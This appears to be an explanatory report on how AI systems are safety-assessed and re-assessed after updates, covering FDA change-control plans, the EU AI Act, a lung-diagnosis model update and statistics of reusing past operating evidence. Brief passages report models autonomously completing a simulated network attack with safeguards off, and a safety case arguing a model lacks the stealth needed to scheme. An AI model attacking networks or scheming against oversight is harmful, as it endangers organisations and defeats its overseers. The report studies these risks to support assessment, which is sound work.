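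In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. The method comes from hardware, where parts wear out at random and engineers have measured how often. Software fails systematically, meaning the same flaw produces the same failure until someone changes the design, so a failure rate for each part does little to uncover the flaw. Threat modelling, which comes from computer security, fits poorly for a different reason. It deals with threats to the system, while a safety assessment deals with harm the system could do to its surroundings.

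Software safety engineering comes closer, but Khlaaf finds a gap there too. Its practitioners can't measure random failures either, so they rely on rigorous construction, with techniques such as formal verification, and demand more rigour where a failure would matter more. This approach assumes that a program's design determines what it does, whereas the design of a learned model determines "how it learns, but not what it will learn".

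Khlaaf proposes using safety engineering to analyse hazards for the whole system, and giving each use of a general-purpose model its own operating domain and assessment. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Assessors would describe each use by its application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake, then work through the combinations. For a skin-cancer classifier, this could identify the hazard that the training images under-represent people with darker skin, which could cause cancers to be missed.

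Work that adapts the older methods answers some of this. Salay and colleagues measured how often a detector misses a car and calculated a crash rate from it. Each miss may be systematic, meaning the detector would always fail on the same picture, but the detector encounters a varying mix of pictures, and engineers can measure a miss rate over a stated mix. This approach suits a narrow detector, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf's objection for a general-purpose model, which has no defined use from which to state a mix.

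Formal verification has also made some progress. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool that can verify, for each image in a test set, that fog below a certain density will not make the model misclassify it. They concede that such techniques do not yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. Adelard accepts that nobody can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional equipment, and asks instead whether the wider system can tolerate the component's failures.

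Khlaaf's demand for a separate assessment of each use is the strongest part of the proposal, because a supplier can share test results with every customer, but only the factory knows where its people walk. The demand is also expensive, and it is hard to apply to an agent, whose use can change with each request. The proposal is better at finding hazards than at measuring them. Khlaaf leaves the likelihood of each hazard outside the paper's scope, as a problem that needs new techniques, so a factory that followed the method would have a good list of hazards but no collision rate to compare with its target.

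### Arguments that a model cannot do something

Developers of general-purpose models argue that a model could not cause a certain harm, even if it or somebody using it tried, because the harm requires a capability the model lacks. If the harm does require that capability and the model does lack it, the developer can rule out that harm without foreseeing every use or showing that the model behaves well in each one.

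The premise about the model rests on its failures in tests, which are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a model can complete a task in one attempt out of twenty. It has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of failing 12 independent attempts in a row, so testers who stop there will more often than not record that it can't do the task. Someone who lets it try 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one success.

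The argument also has to be made again for every more capable model. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how abruptly it can fail. In April 2026 the institute reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, without human help. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

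Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several caveats. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of a security team and the head start are reasons not to assume the same success against a real company. Switching off the safeguards doesn't weaken the result here, because an argument from inability is supposed to hold without them.

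The institute's findings about GPT-5.6 Sol still hold for that model under those conditions. But a safety case that cited those failures to claim "our models cannot do this" would have no support for GPT-6 Astra, and its developer would need an argument about safeguards instead. The test is also much less useful now because it can't rank models that solve it every time, so the institute needs a harder one.

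Assessments of other systems are also in question. A company may have judged its network secure by assuming that an attack of this kind needs a skilled team. That assumption has weakened, even though the company has changed nothing. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience now.

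### When developers have to look again

Inability arguments expire, so developers need a rule for when to repeat the tests. Early rules were based on both growth in training and time. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Both companies have since revised these policies.

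Developers rely on a safety margin between tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the one in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level of capability it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay under the dangerous level. As a hypothetical example, if a score of 80 is dangerous, scores rise by at most 5 points a month, and tests are three months apart, the threshold has to be 80 − 3 × 5, or 65.

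Whether a threshold gives warning depends on the assumed rate of progress and on the score rising gradually. The number of complete solutions to Zero Energy would have been zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and the maximum for GPT-6 Astra, so no threshold on that number could have given a warning. A finer measure, such as how far each attempt got, might have.

The external reviewers raise a more basic concern, which is that the developer is working to increase abilities whose absence its safety case depends on. The safety case relies on the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth and situational awareness that scheming would require, but situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a model more useful. Engineers seldom deliberately weaken something their safety case depends on. The reviewers want a developer to justify how long its safety case will stay valid, and to state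 in the case which observed behaviour would invalidate it. This is stricter than setting a date for the next test, because it commits the developer before the results come in.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires signatories to update their safety assessments both after certain events and at regular intervals. For each model that poses systemic risk, they write a report explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe this explanation no longer holds, for example after further training, access to new tools, a marked change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before release. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such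 as when a model has not changed. They review their overall framework, including its method and categories of risk, at least once a year.

The event triggers matter more than the six-month limit. The institute recorded a first success on a weakly defended network in April and repeated success on its hardest network by December. With reviews only every six months, there could have been just one between those results. New tools are also a sensible trigger, since they can turn a model that only gives advice into an agent without retraining.

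### Robots built on general-purpose models

When a general-purpose model controls a machine, the assessment has to cover the model and the body together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that general knowledge may transfer from one robot to another, but payload, braking, contact forces and safety thresholds are specific to each body. Suppose the factory replaces its flatbed with a robot that has an arm, and later fits a stronger gripper. The model is unchanged and can still recognize a pallet, but the robot's grip force and its stopping distance with a load were tested with the old gripper.

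Some safety measures may not carry over either. The laser scanners protect people from the flatbed by forcing it to stop. For a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something dangerous, an immediate stop can cause harm, so the safe response depends on the task. The factory would have to reconsider the forced stop, even though it doesn't depend on the learned model and had remained valid through every earlier update.

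The survey's rules for change control first require an impact analysis for every change that affects safety. These changes include fine-tuning, new sensors, new tools, different users, network changes and newly discovered hazards. Minor changes may need only targeted tests. A change to the robot's body, physical authority or core behaviour, or to people's exposure to hazards, may require re-evaluating the whole system.

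Adelard is stricter about the model, and expects any change to the training inputs, even to the order of the data, to require complete revalidation. Adelard's rule is safer for fine-tuning, because updated models often fail on cases that their predecessors got right. Targeted tests are easier to defend for the gripper, because engineers can trace from the design which forces and distances have changed.

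## Changes approved in advance and changes that need a new assessment

For many products, the law determines whether a changed version needs a new formal assessment. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the regulator to approve a list of future changes along with the device, and then make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act defines the kind of change that requires a new assessment, and excludes changes the maker planned for in the first one.

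### The American plan

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, generally requires a new application when a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for a model that its maker wants to retrain several times a year. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024. The median review took 151 days for devices that resembled one already on the market and 372 days for new kinds of device.

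A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) avoids these reviews for the changes it lists. FDA set out its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the changed device must reach. FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates install automatically, and whether every hospital receives the same one.
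- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including their effects on the rest of the device.

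One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan for this software allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original. A retrained version that meets this condition needs no new application. If the maker finds that the retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to market the device for that purpose, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

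A listed change can also fall outside the plan because of how the maker carries it out. In another example, a plan for ventilator software allows retraining for a particular group of patients, but FDA would require a new application if the maker had to establish the right answers by a different method than the protocol specifies. A plan for a skin-lesion program allowed new smartphones with suitable ordinary cameras, but FDA would require a new application if the maker switched to a heat-sensing camera or offered the program directly to patients. Selling a device after departing from its plan is generally illegal.

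If a similar scheme covered the factory vehicle, its plan could list retraining on new pictures from the same cameras, with a required detection rate for each lighting condition. The plan could not cover a move to the unfenced loading bay, because that would be a different use.

Plans are optional, and few makers have used them. Almarie and colleagues found plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 devices (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. They suspect that makers are unsure how to put the idea into practice. Timing probably contributed too, since FDA finalised its guidance only in December of that year. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that adding a plan to a device already on sale requires a new application.

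### The European test

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment checks a system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and some AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

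Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

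The idea comes from older EU product law, which the European Commission explains in its Blue Guide of 2022. Under that law, a changed product counts as new if the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a different hazard or raises the level of risk. An update that let the factory vehicle reverse at full speed out of a blocked aisle would create a new hazard, because people may be standing behind it, but retraining the vehicle to recognise dark overalls more reliably would not. Even after the reversing update, the maker would not have to repeat tests of anything the update did not affect, such as the strength of the chassis.

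The AI Act's own test is harder to apply because almost any retraining affects accuracy to some degree, and the Act gives no threshold. CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and worked examples of changes that are and are not substantial modifications. In June 2026, it said the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were still to come, although draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk had appeared.

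Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline for most high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates. The test therefore has almost no track record for AI systems.

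Under both designs, the more changes a maker foresees at the start, the more it can make later without a new assessment. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for providers. A provider could be tempted to describe future changes so vaguely that almost any update would count as foreseen. The FDA guards against this by linking every listed change to a particular test. The Commission could ask for the same link in its guidelines.

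### An update to a lung-disease program

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and telling them apart sometimes takes a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan.

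Version 1 is a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small patterns in a CT scan. Version 2 keeps this network and adds a vision transformer, which divides the scan into patches and weighs how each one relates to the others. The transformer also receives the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath. The program combines the two networks' outputs into one yes-or-no answer. If the extra data are missing, it uses version 1 alone.

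A new type of network with new inputs would normally cast doubt on much of the old evidence. Here the task, the scans and the form of the answer stayed the same, so the developers could run both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
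| Specificity: patients without it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better. The plan only required version 2 to be non-inferior, meaning worse by no more than a preset margin of 10 percentage points.

A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the maker must produce evidence against this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues drew patients at random from the 300, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference between the versions in each draw. They did this 3,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the difference could vary by chance. Version 2 passes if the low end of that range is above −10. The low ends were −1.2 and −0.5, so it passed easily on both measures.

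A non-inferiority test rightly puts the burden of proof on the maker, because a small test set widens the confidence interval and makes the test harder to pass. If the maker only had to show no statistically significant loss, a small test set would make passing easier.

The margin itself is wide. With a true loss of just under 10 points, the program would find 31 of every 100 people with the disease instead of 41, missing about a quarter of those it used to find. With results this variable, version 2 could have found four fewer of the 83 patients than version 1 and still passed.

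IMVARIA based the margin on the low end of the interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity, that was 31.0%, 10 points below the measured 41.0%. The margin therefore reflects how precisely the first study measured the program, and has little to do with how many missed patients doctors would accept. A smaller first study would have produced a wider interval and so a more lenient margin. For specificity, the low end was only about five points below the measured value, so the same 10-point margin is about twice as wide as this method would give.

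A second requirement partly makes up for this. The updated device also had to meet the targets set for the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. If the developers applied the sensitivity target to all 83 patients at the usual 5% significance level, a version would have to find at least 33 of them. A version that found 30 would pass the non-inferiority test but miss the sensitivity target. A fixed minimum like this is a useful addition to any non-inferiority margin.

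The averages also obscure some new errors. The two versions gave different results for 10 of the 300 patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them and version 1 for two. The two patients that version 2 newly got wrong are both among the 137 with thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for. Two errors are too few to show a pattern, but a reviewer would want to see these cases.

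Smaller groups of patients are harder to protect. The plan called for checking that version 2 was also non-inferior in subgroups, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call their subgroup results exploratory and do not base claims on them. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of those with the disease. A group with so few cases could lose a large share of its correct diagnoses with little change in the overall figure.

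The study's authors have a stake in the result, since their affiliations include IMVARIA and they write that they developed Fibresolve. The model's full design is proprietary, and they have not published the outputs for each patient, although they offer them on reasonable request. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but an outside check of the outputs would be more useful here than usual because a PCCP is meant to let a maker release an update without a new FDA review.

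### Small losses and reused test data

If makers compared each update only with the previous version, a series of small losses could pass unnoticed. For example, a program might start with a sensitivity of 41% and lose three points in each of four updates, ending at 29%. With enough test patients, each update would pass a test that allows a 10-point loss from the previous version, but the fourth would fail the same test against the original because its sensitivity is 12 points lower. FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. For Fibresolve's first update, the original and previous versions were the same program, so the distinction will matter only from version 3 onwards.

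American law applies a similar rule to competitors. A company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with that device as it was before any changes under a PCCP. Otherwise a loss of performance allowed under one maker's plan could become the standard for another maker's product.

The European definition also has a fixed starting point, the initial conformity assessment. But a provider who judges each update separately may never assess their combined effect. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has together become a substantial modification. It also warns that the check would add work and could discourage providers from improving their systems. Several of CERRE's corporate members, including Microsoft and Apple, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared,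 though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. The check seems worth doing where the provider keeps the original version and its test data, because one more comparison then takes little effort.

Reusing the same test data makes versions comparable, but the data become less trustworthy each time a developer sees the results. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate versions, all as good as the original, and tests each on the same 83 patients. The interval for Fibresolve's sensitivity implies that chance alone would typically move a score by about 2.6 points. If the candidates' scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average look almost five points better than the original. That apparent gain, which comes only from picking the luckiest candidate, is larger than the gain reported for version 2.

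Nothing suggests that IMVARIA did this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a single planned modification and no overlap between the training patients and the 300 test patients. They also acknowledge that the study is not a new independent validation, because it reuses the test patients. The danger will grow if IMVARIA tests versions 3, 4 and 5 on the same 300 people, because the developers will learn a little more from each published result about which cases are hard.

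Old test data can also stop resembling current patients. The Fibresolve cases date from 2005 to 2018, and scanners and treatment have changed since. FDA asks makers how they will prevent bias from reusing test data, and how they will supplement or replace old data. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original patients for comparing versions and add a fresh group for each new version, whose data the developers see only after they have finalized that version.

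### When a permitted update affects another system

CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers, each assessed separately:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B advises on the dose of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients in System A's high-risk class and looser ones for the rest, so that nurses face fewer false alarms.
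- System D helps staff to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of System C's estimates.

The maker of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The maker's plan covers the update, so under the AI Act it would probably not be a substantial modification. But the scores that Systems B and C now receive have a different meaning from the scores their makers used in testing, and System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

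A better score can lead to worse care, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the old System A rated 300 of 1,000 elderly patients as high-risk and the new one rates only 200 as high-risk, so System C now applies looser thresholds to the other 100. Suppose ten of these 100 deteriorate, and System C catches 95% of such patients with tight thresholds and 80% with loose ones. The expected number it misses rises from 0.5 to 2. System D then receives reassuring estimates for the missed patients and may suggest moving them out of intensive care. System A's maker could truthfully report an improvement, and a test of System C alone, on its old data, would show no change.

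Responsibility is hard to assign because System A's maker followed its plan, System C's maker changed nothing, and the hospital connected the two. CERRE leaves open how regulators should apply the idea of substantial modification when the risk comes from several systems working together. In its guidance, FDA addresses part of the problem by asking makers to consider testing a device together with other equipment that uses its output. This helps only if System A's maker knows which products its customers have connected.

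The hospital is the only party that can see the whole chain. Before switching to the new version of System A, it could run stored patient records through all four systems, once with the old version and once with the new, and count how many alarms and discharge suggestions change. The hospital needs advance notice of the update and a way to postpone it to do this, and it could ask for both when it buys System A.

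### A hiring tool and its supplier's updates

CERRE's other main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, because they alter the system's purpose, data and functions. The retailer would then have the duties of a provider.

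The answer is less clear when only one thing changes. For example, the retailer might use the unchanged system for every job it advertises. This is still recruitment, but a system tested on applications for shop work may rank accountants badly. Whether the intended purpose has changed depends on how narrowly the vendor defined it.

In another variant, the retailer periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The vendor could easily have planned for this, but retraining may affect men and women, or different age groups, differently. A plan that allowed it would therefore need a limit for each group as well as for overall accuracy.

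In a third variant, the retailer uses the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, with no new code or training data. Such changes can matter as much as retraining, as the threshold did in the tuberculosis screening program. A vendor that offers adjustable settings should assess the whole range it allows, so that any choice within it has been foreseen.

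In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the product with a newer one, which significantly changes the accuracy of the product's predictions. CERRE says the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. But a vendor can foresee that its supplier will release a new model without knowing how that model will behave, so a plan that merely mentioned future model upgrades would approve a system nobody had yet tested.

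A better plan would instead specify the test in advance. For example, the vendor could commit to running the same stored applications through both models, comparing the shortlists for each group of applicants, and keeping the old model if any difference exceeded a stated limit. This depends on the supplier keeping the old model available for long enough.

The American plan does not suit such replacements well. FDA staff confirmed in the webinar that the guidance covers generative AI, but the guidance has no specific recommendations for it. A modification protocol is supposed to describe how the maker will manage training data and retrain the model, but a company that rents its model doesn't control the data or the retraining.

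The AI Act deals with some of this by requiring a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. But CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications. CERRE also doubts that the supplier of a model used by thousands of customers could keep track of how they all use it.

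General-purpose assistants are harder still, because they often have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. A company that builds a tool on one to filter job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not altered the model. CERRE considers the legal position unclear when a company gives an assistant to all its staff and people in the hiring department start using it to summarise and compare candidates, without anyone having decided to change its purpose. An assistant that can plan and use tools might even perform such a task as part of a broader request.

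### Hazards that no plan foresaw

Approval in advance works best for a change like Fibresolve's, where the maker can name the change, the task stays the same, and a test exists for the harm the change might cause. It offers much less protection against hazards that nobody knew about when the regulator approved the plan.

Both legal designs apply only when the system changes. When researchers reported that some pedestrian detection systems missed people in reflective clothing, the cars had not changed, so neither design would have applied. Monitoring and other duties to review an assessment are meant to find such problems.

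A later update under an approved plan might not expose the problem either, because the plan's hazard list and test method date from its approval. FDA does ask makers how they will respond to previously unknown risks and whether they can return devices to an earlier version, which prepares them to act once somebody has found the hazard.

Correcting the method can be slower than retraining the model. A maker could probably run a test with reflective clothing in addition to those in its plan, since it would still be following the protocol. But FDA expects most changes to the plan itself to need a new application. The maker would have to apply again to make the new test a condition of every future update, even if the device had not changed.

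## How far past operating experience supports a new version

Operators often argue that a system is safe enough to keep running because it has run for years without a serious accident. This argument works well for a machine that stays the same. If the maker replaces the software every few weeks, most of the record comes from versions no longer in use, and the current version has very little record of its own.

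### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without a failure, and each trial had the same unknown chance p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

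p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the upper bound is about one failure in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

The rule also works for hours of operation. To show that a vehicle has fewer than one serious failure per 100,000 hours, its operator needs about 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred vehicles running day and night accumulate 72,000 hours in a 30-day month, so they would need just over four months. If the maker issues a new release every month and counts only that release's hours, the count never exceeds 72,000. The best upper bound on any release's failure rate would then be 3/72,000 per hour, or one failure per 24,000 hours.

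A month without failures is still evidence that a release is not very bad, but many moderately bad releases would also pass. A release that failed once per 10,000 hours would have less than one chance in a thousand of running for the month's 72,000 hours without a failure. One that failed once per 50,000 hours, twice the permitted rate, would have a 24% chance. A larger fleet would collect the hours sooner, but it would also expose more people to a release that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

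Stricter safety targets require more failure-free operation to demonstrate. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that an automated vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. In civil aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, which by the rule of three would take three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate. Western aviation regulators therefore don't ask for statistical proof about software and instead accept evidence that its developers followed good practice. This approach is harder to apply to automated driving because, as Bishop and colleagues point out, machine learning undermines the mature methods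 for verifying conventional software.

### Credit for replacing a system with a better one

Discarding the old version's operating record seems wasteful if there are good reasons to think the new version is at least as safe. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much of that record an assessor can still use. Its typical case is a nuclear plant replacing the system that shuts down its reactor in an emergency.

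The assessor has to state a belief about the old system, such as being 99% sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and a probability, c, that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues consider every probability distribution that fits these beliefs and report the worst result. The assessor therefore doesn't have to specify a complete distribution for both systems, which ordinary Bayesian statistics would require and few assessors could justify.

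Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system is exactly as good as the old one if the assessor is right, and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. Its expected failure rate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

A 10% doubt has made the estimate about a hundred times worse than the old system's rate. A few tests correct most of this, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. In an example that adds a 1% doubt about the old system, the worst case falls to about 0.005 after the new system passes ten tests without failure, and to 0.00104 after a thousand. It never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has said only that the old system is no worse than 0.001 and the new one is probably no worse than that. Both could have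 a failure rate of exactly 0.001.

To claim more, the assessor needs to know more about the old system. In another example, experience supports a full distribution for the old system's failure rate, with an average of about 0.001. The worst-case estimates for the new system then depend on c as follows:

| Clean tests of the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
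| 1,000 | 0.00067 | 0.00054 |
| 10,000 | 0.00026 | 0.00016 |
| 100,000 | 0.000135 | 0.000039 |
| Limit, however many tests | 0.000105 | 0.000010 |

The extra doubt makes little difference after 1,000 tests, but it more than triples the estimate after 100,000 because, in the worst case, all the doubt falls on the possibility that the old system was exceptionally good and the new one is not.

An assessor with this much doubt may even do better to ignore the old system. In a similar example, where the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests without a failure support an estimated failure rate of 0.000114. The formula behind the rule of three reaches that figure at 99% confidence with about 40,000 tests. If the assessor is instead certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests support an estimate that the formula would need 175,000 to reach. The comparison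 is rough because the first method gives an expected rate and the formula gives an upper bound.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's distribution as the starting belief about the new one. This is optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old. In their example with complete certainty, it would give an expected failure rate of 0.0000089 after 100,000 clean tests, while the worst case is 0.0000263, about three times higher. The old distribution allows for the new system being terrible, but clean tests soon rule that out. The new system would also count as "no worse" if it were mediocre where the old one might have been terrible, and testers need far longer to rule that out.

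### What old driving is worth

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same approach to an automated vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor wants to claim that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving scenarios. The assessor starts out 80% sure that its failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, taken separately, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter.

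After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so roughly eight old winter scenarios add as much confidence as one new summer scenario. Further winter driving raises confidence by smaller and smaller amounts.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats a new version of an autonomous vehicle's software the same way as a move to a new city. Failure-free miles driven by the old version make it less likely that both versions are unsafe, but the old version may have been safe while the new one isn't. If engineers suspect that an update has broken something, even a billion failure-free miles from before the update can't rule that out.

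The software in the winter example stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates for future work. Weather and traffic records can support the belief that summer is no worse than winter, and in the example the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. Updates are likely to be harder to assess because there is no comparable record of what retraining has done to a model.

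Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has quantified the belief that a new system is no worse than the old one. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious probability, because programmers improve software more often than they damage it. They also explain that a new component can meet its specification more reliably than the old one did and still make the system worse, if the specification misstates what the rest of the system needs. Sheng and Lu found new errors in all five of the language-model updates they measured, which is another reason not to assume a high probability for a learned model, especially for a single hazard.

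### Extending operation in stages

Operators of automated vehicles usually start with a small fleet and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast the fleet can safely grow. They ask how likely the fleet is to complete a given amount of further driving without a mishap, which is easier to answer than whether its accident rate is below one per 100 million miles.

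The assessor again needs a belief from before the driving began, based on how the developers designed and tested the vehicle. Suppose the assessor was 90% sure that the vehicle would never cause a mishap. If that belief is wrong, the vehicle has some chance q of a mishap on each mile. After n clean miles, the chance of another m clean miles is

[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q, so a cautious assessor uses the value that makes a future mishap most likely. That value is moderate, because a large q would probably have caused a mishap already and a tiny one is unlikely to cause any soon. The chance of a mishap is at most 2.6% if the next stretch is as long as the clean record, and at most 4.9% if it is three times as long. An operator that accepts a 5% risk can therefore plan for about three times the distance already driven. Bishop and colleagues call this limit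 the "confidence horizon", and it grows as clean miles accumulate.

The horizon is sensitive to the starting belief. An assessor who was only 80% sure could support less than one further stretch of the same length at the same 5% risk. A growing fleet also reaches the horizon sooner. If the starting belief is 90% and the fleet has driven a million clean miles, it will reach the horizon in about 30 weeks at 100,000 miles a week, or in about six weeks if the fleet is five times as large.

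Strong prior confidence in the vehicles' safety also reduces the number of miles needed to test them against human drivers. Bishop and colleagues report that the number would fall from 275 million to 69 million for an assessor who was 90% sure that the vehicles were a hundred times safer than the target. It is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence before the vehicles have driven far.

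In its basic form, the method assumes that the chance of a mishap is the same on every mile. A software update breaks this assumption. The operator must then restart the count or argue that the new version is no worse, which brings back the problem of how to justify that belief.

### Records that pool many releases

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, publishes a large driving record that spans many software releases. According to Waymo (2026), its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault. EVwire puts these reductions at 45, 306 and 707 crashes, which implies about 48 serious-injury crashes for human drivers over the same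 distance and about three for Waymo.

Outside researchers have also compared the crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* cautions that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so the comparison depends on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily.

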